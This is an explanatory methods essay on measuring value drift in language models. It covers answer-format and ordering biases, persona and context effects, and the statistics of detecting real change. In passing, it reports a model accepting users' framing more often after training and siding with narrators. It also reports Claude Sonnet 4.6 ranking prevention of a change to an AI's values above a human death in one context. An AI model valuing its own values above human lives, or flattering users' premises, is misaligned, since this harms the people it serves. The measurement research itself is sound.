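The bias m is how far a feature such as the word "yes" shifts the model toward or away from an option, measured in the same units as the stance. The width s describes how gradually the answers change as the stance moves from one side to the other. If s is small, the model almost always answers one way as soon as its stance leaves the balance point.

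| Stance θ | Bias m | Width s | p₊ | p₋ | z | b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.998 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0 |

The model in the first two rows has the same bias in both. On a dilemma where it leans only slightly toward the cost-benefit option, the bias lowers the share of answers choosing that option from 95% to 27%. On a dilemma where it strongly favors one option, the share falls only from 99.8% to 92%, which an evaluator would need many runs to notice. The second dilemma is saturated, meaning the model answers it the same way nearly every time, so even a large bias barely shows. A questionnaire made up of such dilemmas would make any model look free of bias.

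A small b can therefore have several causes. For GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning off, 17 of the 18 dilemmas lay near the balance point, where a bias should show, and Huang's estimate of m for the word effect was −0.03 (interval −0.12 to 0.09). This is fairly good evidence that the word effect is small, although the same configuration had a verdict attachment of +0.22 when it answered with letters. Gemini 3 Flash had only three dilemmas near the balance point, and its b may be small because two large biases, toward the word "no" and toward the first option, offset each other. Opus 5 at maximum reasoning had an s of 0.03, which is so steep that its answers constrain m only loosely.

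Huang tested the equation on Claude Haiku 4.5, using the values of m and s from the original 20 dilemmas to predict the average biases on ten new ones before decoding the yes-or-no answers. The predicted word effect was −0.44 and the observed one was −0.49. The predicted position effect was −0.37 and the observed one was −0.32. Predictions for single dilemmas were poor, with correlations of .20 for word and .39 for position, and reusing the average from the original dilemmas would have predicted the position effect better than the equation did. The equation therefore describes averages reasonably well but is not accurate enough to correct individual items.

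### A smaller bias can look like a change of values

The usual remedy is to ask both forms and average the results. In Huang's model, this cancels the bias's effect on the sign of z, which always matches the sign of θ, but the size of z still depends on the bias.

Suppose the first row of the table describes a model in March, and the third row describes it in June, after the developer has removed the bias. Now m is 0, the stance and the width are unchanged, and z has risen from 0.22 to 0.46. Averaged over the two forms, the model picks the cost-benefit option 73% of the time instead of 61%. An evaluator who had balanced the questions would still report a shift of 12 percentage points toward cost-benefit reasoning, even though the model's stance is the same.

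The distortion comes from averaging probabilities, which can't go above 1 or below 0. The log-odds of an answer, ln(p / (1 − p)), have no such limits. In Huang's model they equal (θ + m)/s for one form and (θ − m)/s for the other, so m cancels and their average is θ/s. In the example, the log-odds are 3 and −1 in March and 1 and 1 in June, so the average is 1 in both months.

If a model gives the same answer in all eight runs, the estimated probability is 0 or 1 and the log-odds are infinite. This happens most often with saturated items. The evaluator then has to read the token probabilities, collect more runs, or add a small correction to the counts.

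Log-odds also still depend on s, which can change just as easily. Opus 5's average rating over the 18 dilemmas was nearly the same with reasoning off (0.04) as with maximum reasoning (0.03), but its average z from letter answers rose from 0.07 to 0.35. In both settings, its ratings favour the cost-benefit option in 13 dilemmas and the moral rule in five. A perfectly decisive model with those leanings would have an average z of (13 − 5)/18, or 0.44. Maximum reasoning made Opus 5's answers more decisive, which brought z closer to that limit. An evaluator who had only the letter answers could easily have mistaken this for a greater willingness to sacrifice rules for outcomes.

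When comparing versions, it is therefore safer to give both all the forms, report b next to z, and check any change in z against ratings. Free text offers a second check. Huang asked 21 of the configurations to state in their own words what they would do, and two other models classified the decisions. The classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the responses and never assigned a response to opposite sides. Huang correlated each configuration's free-text stance with θ across dilemmas, and the median correlation was .87. That is far better than the agreement van Nuenen and Sachdeva found for free responses to personal conflicts, probably because Huang's prompt described two courses of action and required a choice.

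### Reversing pairs and rating scales

A forced choice between two outcomes avoids yes and no, but one outcome still has to come first. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues asked five models which of two scenes was morally worse. The scenes broke different principles, such as loyalty, fairness or sanctity. Each model was given six sets of scenes, with the pairs in both orders. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and set, reversing the pairs changed the ranking of the principles or how the choices failed to form one.

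This is a strict test, since a ranking of seven principles changes as soon as two near-equal neighbours swap places. But some changes were much bigger. In one set, reversing the pairs moved physical harm in Grok's ranking from the worst violation to the second least bad.

Averaging the choices over all sets and both orders hid the problem. Four of the five models then had an orderly ranking with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at or near the bottom, much like most people's. But these averaged rankings matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. An evaluator looking for drift can still average over orders, but should also keep the results for each order.

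The options on a rating scale can also be listed in reverse. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) put 62 World Values Survey questions to nine models, all now old. They asked each model every question 25 times in its original form and 25 times after each of 11 changes, such as typing errors, a paraphrase, an added middle option or a reversed list of options, for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews.

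All nine models favoured the last option. When the first option was moved to the end, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose it 27% more often and Llama-3.3-70B 118% more often. For Llama-3.1-8B the increase was over 2,000%, from a very low starting point. People also tend to favour the last option when an interviewer reads the list aloud, but on paper they tend to favour the first.

Rupprecht and colleagues also counted how often a change left the distribution of the 25 answers to a question exactly the same. Reversing the options did so for 69% of the questions with Gemini 1.5 Pro, 50% with Llama-3.3-70B and none with the smallest Llama model. For Gemini, the figure was 53% after a paraphrase alone and 24% after a paraphrase combined with the reversal. An evaluator who varies one feature at a time can miss such combined effects.

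These percentages overstate how much the changes mattered, especially for small models, because sampling noise alone can prevent an exact match. If a model gives one answer 95% of the time and another 5% of the time, two batches of 25 answers to the same prompt will have the same counts only about 27% of the time. The preference for the last option is better evidence, because random noise would not favour one end of the list in all nine models.

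Reversing the answer scale can shift answers much more than any plausible drift would. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that reversal moved the average answers of a small model, with 3.5 billion parameters, by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. That would be about one point on a six-point questionnaire. The paper's remedy was to reverse the scale in half of the runs.

The direction of the effect varies between models, so no fixed correction would work for all of them. Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?*, tested eight open models on 1,235 opinion questions, with five rewordings of the answer scale, six option orders and four label formats. Base models favoured the first options and sometimes took opposite sides on the same question. Training as an assistant cut the variance of the answers by about half. Moore and colleagues found base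 models more consistent than chatbots across paraphrases, but that advantage did not extend to rearranged scales. In Huang's yes-or-no questions, the two Gemini models favoured the first option and most Claude models favoured the last, but changing the labels could reverse the direction for the same model.

Option labels can also make answers less consistent. In the study by Kandlinger and colleagues, the trained assistants answered more consistently in random order when the options had no letters or numbers. The researchers attribute this to conflicts between a label and the option it stands for. Without labels, an evaluator has to read the answer from its text, which complicates scoring.

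### When earlier questions change later answers

The order of the questions can matter as well as the order of the options, if the model can see its earlier answers. The largest study of this effect, *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* by Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, used personality questionnaires. Models rated 71 statements from 1 to 5: the 44 in the Big Five Inventory, a standard personality test, and 27 about manipulativeness, narcissism and callousness. The study's framework, PERSIST, produced more than two million answers.

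In the basic experiment, 23 open models answered the statements one after another in 250 random orders, with a single conversation for each order. The temperature was 0, so differences between the runs came almost entirely from the order. Larger models varied less, but even for those with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same statement had standard deviations above 0.3 points.

If a model answers "4" in 90% of the orders and "5" in the other 10%, the standard deviation is 0.3, which is modest for one statement. In a values questionnaire with three items per value, the same spread would give each value score a standard deviation of about 0.17 if the items varied independently, and more if changing the order shifted them in the same direction. Even 0.17 is nearly as large as the 0.2 drop in a caring score, from 1.1 to 0.9, that an evaluator might take for drift.

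Tosato and colleagues then varied other conditions:

- **Rewording.** They used 100 paraphrases of each statement, which another model wrote and two of the researchers checked. In models with more than 50 billion parameters, paraphrasing added variation beyond that from the order. In smaller models it made no significant difference. Only four models were in the larger group.
- **Statements adapted to chatbots.** "Is depressed, blue", for instance, became "Focuses on negative aspects". The answers varied about as much as before, so statements that make no sense for a machine are not the main cause.
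- **Personas.** Models that answered as a Buddhist monk varied less than the plain assistant, and models that answered as a person with schizophrenia varied more.
- **Reasoning.** Answers varied more when models reasoned first, and in one family the variation increased with the amount of reasoning. The models nevertheless usually gave their chosen answer a higher probability.

This result for reasoning and Huang's finding that reasoning reduces word and position effects can both be true, because an average bias can shrink while the spread of answers grows. Huang estimated the average effect of a feature on the answer, while Tosato and colleagues measured the total spread. They also ran the reasoning comparison at a temperature of 0.6, where each run can produce a different argument and a different rating. The final answer can still have a high probability within each run, because once the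 model has written an argument for "4", the digit "4" is nearly certain to follow.

Tosato and colleagues note that reordering the questions adds variation only when earlier questions remain in the conversation. An evaluator can therefore eliminate the effect by asking each question in a new conversation, as Huang did. Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the architecture for consistent behaviour, but this finding supports the narrower claim that much of the variation comes from asking all the questions in the same conversation.

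Across paraphrases, the four largest models were more consistent when they could see their previous answers than when each question was asked in a separate conversation, whereas smaller models were much less consistent. The larger models' extra consistency is weak evidence of stable traits, because a model that repeats what it has just said would show it too. Seeing previous answers also makes the items less independent, which would raise internal consistency.

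Studies with other questionnaires confirm that the effect depends on the model. In *CAPE* (2025), the personality profiles of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo stayed much the same across three question orders, while those of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.1-8B shifted, especially when all the questions about one trait were grouped together. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), a random order raised average answers by 0.05 to 0.30 points on five-point scales in a simulated survey about media use. Vasilyev's reshuffled lists of political judgments are probably another case of the effect.

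People seem less sensitive to question order than language models, but the evidence is limited. In a survey experiment on affordable housing, *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), question order changed the estimated effect of a project's distance in all four models tested. For human respondents, the change was too small to distinguish from zero. The study did not test whether the change differed between models and people, and a significant result in one group with a non-significant result in the other does not establish a difference.

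Asking questions in a fixed order may not make scores comparable between versions of a model. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) finds that a model's earlier answers influence its later ones through internal mechanisms that differ between models, between releases with different later training, and between system prompts. An update could therefore change the scores on a fixed list of questions by changing how strongly the model follows its previous answers.

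### Training a model to reverse itself less often

Developers can also reduce order effects in the model itself. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, on 156 dilemmas from classic novels. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from the standpoint of an ethical theory such as utilitarianism. It then compared every pair of its arguments in both orders and was rewarded for those it judged better. If its preference reversed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. The training rewarded the quality of the arguments, so any greater consistency on other moral questions was a side effect.

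The researchers tested the model on 680 morally ambiguous scenarios that were not part of the training. Swapping the order of the two options reversed the model's verdict in 14.3% of cases before training and 6.6% afterwards.

Other measures of its judgment did not improve. On 1,391 requests for personal advice, the share of replies that accepted the user's framing of the problem rose from 5.2% to 7.5% when the model scored its own replies, and by 4.3 percentage points when a larger model scored them. The trained model sided with the narrator of a conflict, whichever party was narrating, almost as often as before (44.0%, down from 45.3%). Its accuracy in identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

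Putting four examples in the prompt, without any training, had an even more lopsided effect. Reversals fell to 2.1%, but the model accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of its replies. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model under pressure to reach a verdict takes the premise in the prompt because it is the nearest one available. The evidence comes from one small model with a single training run per setting, so it can't establish that training for decisiveness generally has this effect. It does show that a model can become less sensitive to one change in the prompt while becoming more sensitive to another.

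Even the fall in reversals is ambiguous, because the trained model also became much more decisive. Indirect or hedged advice fell from 25.5% to 6.2% of its replies. In Huang's terms, the width s may have shrunk while the order bias m stayed the same. For a dilemma with stance θ = 0.6 and bias m = 0.4, the two orders produce opposite verdicts about 40% of the time when s = 0.4, but only about 12% of the time when s = 0.1.

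## Personas, earlier conversation and the task at hand

Users rarely ask a model about values without any prior context. A company may have told the model to play a character, the user may have been chatting with it about chess, or the question may come up while the model is writing a news article. The model can answer the same item differently in each of these cases, even when the wording is identical.

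Whether the difference is measurement error depends on the task the surrounding text sets. A persona changes the task, so if the prompt begins "You are Joe Biden", the model should answer as Biden would, and a model that keeps giving its usual answers has failed. The answers still contain error if they vary while the persona stays the same, or if two descriptions of the same person produce different answers.

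Earlier conversation usually doesn't change what the user is asking for. A user who has just discussed a chess opening and a user who has just written a poem want the same thing when they ask how important tradition is, so a difference between the answers is error. Earlier conversation changes the request when it bears on the question, for instance if the user has mentioned that the patient in a dilemma refused treatment.

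Changes in a model's answers between tasks are harder to judge. A model asked to pick the country with the more interesting culture for a school essay has the same options as one asked the bare question, but it also has to consider who will read the essay. A human ghostwriter might choose differently for a tabloid and a textbook without changing their mind. But it is hard to see why a death should matter less in a school essay.

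### The order of people and the order of values

Psychologists who follow people over years distinguish two kinds of stability. Rank-order stability concerns one value and many people: if Ann cares more about tradition than Ben does at 20, does she still do so at 28? Ipsative stability concerns one person and many values: if Ann puts kindness above tradition and tradition above power, does she keep that ranking? Researchers calculate both by correlating two rankings. With Spearman's formula,

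ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of people or values in the ranking and d is how many places each one has moved.

Suppose a model plays a monk, a teacher and a banker, and answers a questionnaire as each of them, once after a chat about chess and again after a chat about poetry.

| | Benevolence | Tradition | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monk, after chess | 5.6 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
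| Teacher, after chess | 5.2 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Banker, after chess | 4.8 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Monk, after poetry | 4.9 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| Teacher, after poetry | 5.2 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Banker, after poetry | 5.5 | 4.7 | 1.5 |

All three characters put benevolence first and power last both times, so ipsative stability is 1. But the monk and the banker nearly swapped profiles. The order of the characters reversed on every value, so rank-order stability is −1. A researcher who looked only at each character's ranking of values would conclude that the chat had no effect.

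An evaluator who follows a single model has no population to rank and can calculate only the ipsative measure, which is not very sensitive to drift. A caring score can fall from 1.1 to 0.9 without changing rank, and if two neighbouring values out of ten swap places, ρ is still .99.

### Values after a chat about chess

Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, introduced these measures to research on language models. They tested 21 models from six families, all now old, with the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire, which is scored for ten values. The models played 60 characters from Tolkien's novels or 50 famous people such as Marilyn Monroe. A second copy of the same model played the user and opened with one of five messages: a request for a joke, a poem to write together, a sentence to check for grammar, a question about the battle of Hastings, or the chess move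 "1. e4". The two copies exchanged three more messages, and then the "user" asked a questionnaire item. The "user" asked each item separately, after the same conversation.

Kovač and colleagues compared how the characters ranked on each value after conversations on different topics. They also ran the models without a persona and compared each model's own ranking of the ten values across topics. Their human benchmark came from two long-term studies of young people. The table shows the two models that did best.

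| Respondents | Rank-order stability | Ipsative stability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | .43 (Tolkien), .50 (famous people) | .84 (no persona) |
| Qwen-72B | .24 (Tolkien), .46 (famous people) | .73 (no persona) |
| People, from age 10 to 12 | .57 | .66 |
| People, from age 20 to 28 | .66 | .59 |

The comparison favours the models, because eight years of growing up should change a person's values more than a few lines about chess change a model's answers. Kovač and colleagues therefore draw a conclusion only where models score below people. No model kept the rank order of its characters as stable as it was in the human samples. Mixtral's ipsative scores were above the human figures, but that doesn't show that its values are steadier than a 20-year-old's.

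The characters also became more alike as the chat went on. In conversations of 43 messages, Mixtral's rank-order stability for the Tolkien characters fell from .42 to .15, while its ipsative stability hardly changed. If the noise stayed the same, the ratio of true variance to noise fell from .42/.58 to .15/.85, so the differences between characters shrank by about half. Kovač and colleagues confirmed that the characters were drifting toward a similar profile.

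These figures don't isolate the effect of the topic. The software recorded the most probable answer to each item, so random sampling didn't affect the answers directly, but it did affect the preceding conversations. Two chats about chess might also have produced different orders. The distinction matters little to an evaluator, since neither the topic nor the accidental wording of a chat should affect a character's view of tradition.

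Newer models can give stable questionnaire answers while the persona fades from their behaviour. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. They measured ADHD symptoms, not values. The models played people with few, moderate or many symptoms and chatted for 18 turns with a neutral partner. After turns 6, 12 and 18, each model filled in a symptom questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. Three of the models also acted as observers and rated what every model, including themselves, had said so far.

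For characters with many symptoms, the self-report rose by 0.2 points between turn 6 and turn 18, but the observers' rating fell by 3.5. For moderate symptoms, the self-report did not change and the observers' rating fell by 2.4. One likely reason is that the persona description stays in the prompt and nearly contains the answers, so the model can fill in the questionnaire correctly at any point, while keeping up the behaviour in an unrelated chat is harder. Kovač and colleagues gave their models only a name and a short description, which may be why the models' questionnaire scores did change.

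*Echoes of Deeds* (2026) placed an account of past good or bad deeds before a moral choice whose wording and options stayed the same. Good deeds shifted later choices more than bad deeds in all but the smallest of eight models. A model may reasonably treat such a history as part of a role and stay in character. That explanation is less convincing when the deeds are someone else's. Attributing them to a different named person weakened the effect in four models, but the history still shifted choices in three.

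Earlier questions in the same survey can also affect a model's answers, as the studies of question order found. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) put questions about healthcare ethics to 19 model configurations, once in a continuing conversation and once with each question on its own. Allocating treatment at random between two patients was the most common choice in both formats, but its share fell from 83% in the conversation to 64% for separate questions. The paper concludes that its main patterns hold in both formats, which is fair for a comparison between people and models. But an evaluator who switched from the conversation to separate questions between test and retest would have seen a drop of 19 percentage points without any change to the models.

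### What a persona changes

Measuring a persona's effect requires separating it from sampling noise. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) had 15 models answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire as each of 100 personas, ten times per item, at a temperature of 0.1. For each model, they calculated the standard deviation of repeated answers under the same persona and the standard deviation of the average answers across personas. Both are averaged over the 30 items and use the questionnaire's scale from 0 to 5.

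The noise differed widely between models. The SD of repeated answers was about 0.01 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 0.3 for DeepSeek V3 and Grok 4. The effect of the persona was much more uniform, with an SD between 0.66 and 1.04 points. Noise and persona effect were almost uncorrelated across models (r = −.03), so a model whose repeated answers barely vary can be as easy to steer with a persona as a noisy one. Costa and colleagues infer that later training determines the noise, while initial training on text determines how far personas move the answers. This is plausible, since the company that made a model accounts for nearly all the differences in noise, but they did not test models before and after the later training.

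A change of 0.66 to 1.04 points is considerable on a six-option scale, but *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and Cho, 2026) reports that values persist across personas. The researchers gave seven older models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3 Opus, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the 57-item Portrait Values Questionnaire. Each model answered as 200 personas built from random details such as age, income, religion, occupation and country. On average, about 60% of the answers fell on one option.

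The two results conflict less than they seem to. If 60% of personas choose one option and the rest split evenly between the two adjacent options, the answers have an SD of 0.63 points, close to the lower end of the range Costa and colleagues found. Whether to call this pattern "inertia" or "susceptibility" is largely a matter of emphasis.

Lee and colleagues measure inertia as

I = 1 − H / log₂ 6

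where H is the entropy of the answers in bits, a measure of how evenly they spread over the six options. I is 1 if every persona gives the same answer and 0 if all options are equally common. An even split between two options gives .61. Fairness scored .50 and care .46, while loyalty, authority and purity scored between .17 and .20. That order of the two groups held for all seven models.

Some of the evidence for a fixed orientation behind the personas is weak. Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with three sets of 200 personas, and the models' average answers correlated above .99 between sets. But the average over 200 randomly assembled personas would be stable even if each persona changed the answers drastically. They also randomised the order of the items for 60 personas and report a correlation of .77 with the answers given in the original order. The five foundation scores they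 publish for the two orders correlate at only about .49, and purity replaces care as the highest-scoring foundation. Better evidence is that in the three models for which they give figures, the ranking of values without a persona correlated at .90 or higher with the average ranking under personas.

It also matters which answers should change with the persona. A person's income is a poor reason to change an answer about hurting a defenceless animal, so a good simulation may show high inertia on care. Religion is a better reason to change an answer about tradition. In three models, average tradition scores ranged from 2.48 for non-religious personas to 4.32 for Orthodox Christians. Religion had only a small effect on universalism, the value that covers concern for all people and nature, and the persona's sex had a negligible effect on every value. Lee and colleagues caution that the models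 may be reproducing stereotypes about religious people.

*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with those of real people. It gave two small open models 31 questions from the World Values Survey, with personas copied from the records of American respondents. Llama-2-13B matched the real person's answer 36.6% of the time with the persona and 37.0% without it. Qwen3-4B matched it 39.8% of the time with the persona and 39.1% without it. Random guessing would match 27.3%. The persona hardly changed accuracy on most questions, but changed it a lot on a few. We can't tell how much of this was noise, because the models gave only one answer per person and question. A persona can also change answers without changing accuracy, by correcting some and spoiling as many others.

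Asking a model to answer as a well-known politician can greatly change the values it expresses. Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B choose between outcomes as various American politicians. The resulting value scales for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at .98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at .13. The difference between Sanders and Trump reflects the personas, not measurement error.

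The wording of a persona can introduce error, though. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues described the same characters either in sentences or as ratings on seven-point scales. In single-turn tests, characters with moderate symptoms scored 21.1 out of 36 with the sentences and 15.1 with the ratings. Characters with many symptoms scored slightly lower with the sentences, 28.2 against 30.1. In the study's breakdown of the variance, the prompt accounts for only 0.5% and the persona for 92.3%, but the prompt's share includes only shifts common to all characters, so differences in opposite directions partly cancel. The persona's share is also large because the characters' average scores range so widely, from 1.2 to 29.0.

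### The same choice in a news article and a Reddit post

A task changes the context without telling the model to be someone else. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) put the same choices into five contexts: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a video blog script, and a neutral prompt with only the question. One line at the top named the task, and another after the options told the model to reason within it. The model could write up to 768 tokens before answering "A" or "B". Five models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) made over 1.2 million choices in total.

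About half of the choices were between countries. For each pair drawn from a set of 15, the models had to say which country has better vibes, more beautiful people, cooler people or a more interesting culture. Two other questions, about democracy and life expectancy, have more objective answers. The models saw each pair 20 times in both orders in every context. Trhlik and colleagues then discarded choices that changed with the order, about a fifth of the total, so order effects can't explain the results.

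Five models, six questions and ten pairs of contexts gave 300 comparisons. In 37% of them, the two contexts produced significantly different choices, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The share was 40% for the subjective questions and 31% for the objective ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, with 33 significant differences out of 60, and the small Llama was the least sensitive, with 15.

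Trhlik and colleagues also checked ordinary prompt variation on the larger Llama. Changing the context made a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons, paraphrasing the prompt in three of 30 and changing the temperature in eight of 150. These counts show that an effect exists but give little indication of how large it is, because even a small shift becomes significant with enough data. The gap between the average ranks of richer and poorer countries is a better guide to size. In a ranking of 15, this gap varied between contexts by an average of 1.9 places on subjective questions and 0.4 on objective ones. All five models moved toward the poorer countries in the video script and toward the richer ones in the neutral prompt.

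In the other experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes concerning human lives, money, animals, the power of AI systems, world events and their own survival. For each context, Trhlik and colleagues fitted a separate utility model of the kind Mazeika and colleagues used, and set the utility of "no change" to zero.

The broad order of outcomes barely changed between contexts, and rankings from two contexts correlated at .96 on average, because a cure for Alzheimer's ranked far above a nuclear war in every context. The changes in order were among similar outcomes. A typical outcome moved by 2.5 places out of 50, and 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. For outcomes about human lives, the correlation between the two most dissimilar contexts averaged only .71 across models. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing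 a change to an AI's values above preventing one death there when given the school essay. This fell to two regions with the video script and none in the other contexts.

Exchange rates between outcomes varied most. For each pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues divided one utility by the other and compared the largest ratio from the five contexts with the smallest. For the median pair, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. For human life against a large sum of money, it was about 1.9 times the smallest.

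The 2.47 compares the two most extreme of five contexts, while the typical difference between any two was a factor of 1.55. A ratio becomes unstable when the utility in the denominator is close to zero. If that utility rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the ratio falls to a third although the model's preference has hardly changed. This probably explains why the gap between the most extreme contexts exceeds a factor of 22 for a tenth of the pairs. The checks with paraphrases and temperatures covered only the country questions, so there is no estimate of how much exchange rates vary when the context stays the same.

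Nor is a ratio of utilities the same as an exchange rate in the earlier work. Mazeika and colleagues asked about different quantities N of each good and fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

from which they worked out how many lives in one country the model treats as equal to one life in another. On such a curve with a = 1, raising the utility by 0.7 takes twice as many lives. The 2.47 therefore describes how the fitted utilities changed relative to each other, and it could correspond to a larger or smaller change in the number of lives.

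### Coherent utilities and a change of task

Mazeika and colleagues concluded that large models have coherent value systems. Part of their evidence was that the largest models had less than a 1% chance of showing circular preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. They also tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini kept the same utilities when the form of the question changed. They asked it in seven languages, added typing errors, reworded it, relabelled the options and put long software bug reports before it. The utilities correlated highly across all these versions.

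These results are compatible with those of Trhlik and colleagues. A bug report gives the model a lot to read, but the model still answers the preference question as a separate question rather than as part of a task for someone else. The two groups also emphasise different statistics. Mazeika and colleagues correlated whole lists of utilities, and by a similar measure the five task contexts would also look robust, at .96. High correlations over a wide range of outcomes can hide changes in how a model compares one life with another, so the bug-report test may have missed such changes too.

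A model can also be coherent within each context without being stable across contexts. It could rank all 50 outcomes without contradiction when the context is a news article, do the same when the context is a Reddit post, and produce two different rankings.

### Whether models have fixed values

Trhlik and colleagues conclude that a model has a family of stances that depend on context, and that its measured values are well defined only in the context of the measurement. Their case can be set out in steps:

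1. A model has a fixed value only if its answers to the same value question agree in every context, apart from noise.
2. Models' answers differ between contexts by more than noise.
3. No context shows the model's real values better than the others do.
4. Therefore models have no fixed values, only values in a context.

The evidence that answers differ by more than noise is good for the country rankings and for similar outcomes, but poor for the broad order of outcomes. The argument therefore shows at most that models have no fixed values in close comparisons. A model that ranks preventing nuclear war near the top in all five contexts meets the condition in the first step for that preference.

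The claim that no context is special is harder to settle. The neutral prompt, a bare question that researchers usually treat as the baseline, gave the second most unusual utilities of the five contexts, after the Reddit post. It also produced formal, heavily hedged reasoning, much like the school essay did. So it isn't an average of the others, but there could still be reasons to prefer it, such as that users often ask bare questions.

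One could also look for the model's real values in its internal activity. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a formula that computes a score from a model's internal activity, to predict which of two tasks Gemma-3-27B would choose. The probe was trained on the default assistant persona, where it scored harmless tasks above harmful ones. When the model played an evil character, the same probe scored harmful tasks higher. Its scores correlated at .24 with the evil character's preferences, although those preferences correlated at −.15 with the assistant's. Adding the probe's direction to the model's internal activity also changed which tasks the model chose under every persona, so the personas share some of the mechanism that produces preferences. Gilg and colleagues looked for a common set of preferences behind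 all the personas and found no clear sign of one.

The main objection is that the first step requires something people don't do either. Someone who values honesty can tell the truth in court and still make things up in a novel. The value is a rule whose result depends on the situation, and the person has changed only if the rule has. On this view, a model that favours richer countries in a neutral prompt and poorer ones in a video script may be following one stable rule about audiences. This interpretation fits the findings that all five models shifted in the same direction and that religion changes a persona's tradition score far more than its universalism score.

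But one could use this objection to excuse any set of answers, because one can always invent a rule that produces them. A rule is worth calling a value only if it can be used to predict other answers. It should give the same answers when the same contexts recur, and it should extend to similar new contexts, for example from a school essay to a university essay. It should also respond to features that matter to the question. The effect of chess and poetry on Tolkien's characters fails that last test, and it is hard to think of a defensible rule by which an AI's values would outrank a human life in a school essay but not in a news article.

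The argument therefore refutes the idea that one score describes a model in every context. Models may still have stable dispositions, because nobody has yet tested whether the shifts between tasks are predictable in new contexts. Trhlik and colleagues also leave open whether a task changes a model's preferences or only its prediction of what the user wants to hear.

### Choosing contexts for a reference set

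As with wording, whether variation across contexts counts as error depends on the claim. An evaluator can fix one context and learn about that context, or sample several and learn about the model's use more widely. Sampling several adds variance, because an update may change the answers in a news article more than in a chat. In generalizability theory, this is an interaction between version and context.

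Suppose single answers have an SD of 0.5, the true change between versions varies across contexts with an SD of 0.15, and the evaluator can collect 100 answers from each version. If all of them come from one context, the estimated change in that context has a standard error of √(2 × 0.5²/100), or 0.07. As an estimate of the average change over all contexts, the same result has a standard error of √(0.07² + 0.15²), or 0.17. Collecting ten answers per version in each of ten contexts reduces this to √(0.07² + 0.15²/10), or 0.09.

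That calculation assumes both versions get the same ten contexts, so that any lasting difference between contexts cancels. If the evaluator draws new contexts for the second version, and average scores differ between contexts with an SD of 0.3, the standard error rises back to about 0.16. It is therefore best to choose the contexts once, from the tasks people actually give the model, and to report the change in each context as well as the average, because opposite shifts in two contexts can cancel in the average and look like stability.

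A model that plays a monk well will give a monk's answers before and after an update, so a reference set made up of strong personas mostly tests role-playing and could miss a change in the model's default values. It makes sense to include a persona if the company's product uses it, and to score its answers separately.

To test how earlier conversation affects the answers, an evaluator can put the same saved transcript before the questions each time or let each model version hold its own conversation. A saved transcript removes the random variation between chats, but the newer version then has to continue from replies it might never have written. Live conversations avoid this problem and are closer to real use, but they need many repetitions because answers can differ between chats even within the same version.

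## How large a change must be before it counts as drift

An evaluator who infers drift from a changed questionnaire score is relying on an argument:

1. Both administrations used the same instrument under the same settings.
2. If the model's values had not changed, its scores would have stayed the same, apart from measurement error.
3. The scores changed by more than measurement error.
4. Nothing else that affects the answers changed.
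5. Therefore, the model's values changed.

An evaluator can use good records to confirm that the instrument stayed the same, but must separately rule out other causes of a score change, such as a new hidden instruction. To account for measurement error, the evaluator also needs statistics to establish how far scores move when nothing has changed, and whether an update can move them without changing the model's values.

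### From the error of a score to the error of a change

The typical error of a single score is its standard error of measurement (SEM). Psychologists calculate it from the standard deviation of the scores in a group and their reliability r:

SEM = SD × √(1 − r)

In the earlier example, the observed scores of models from many companies have an SD of 0.63 and a reliability of .90, so the SEM is 0.63 × √0.10, or 0.20. For successive versions of one model, the observed SD is 0.22 and the reliability is .20, so the SEM is also 0.20. The SD and the reliability must come from the same group, because combining the first group's SD with the second group's reliability would give an SEM of 0.57.

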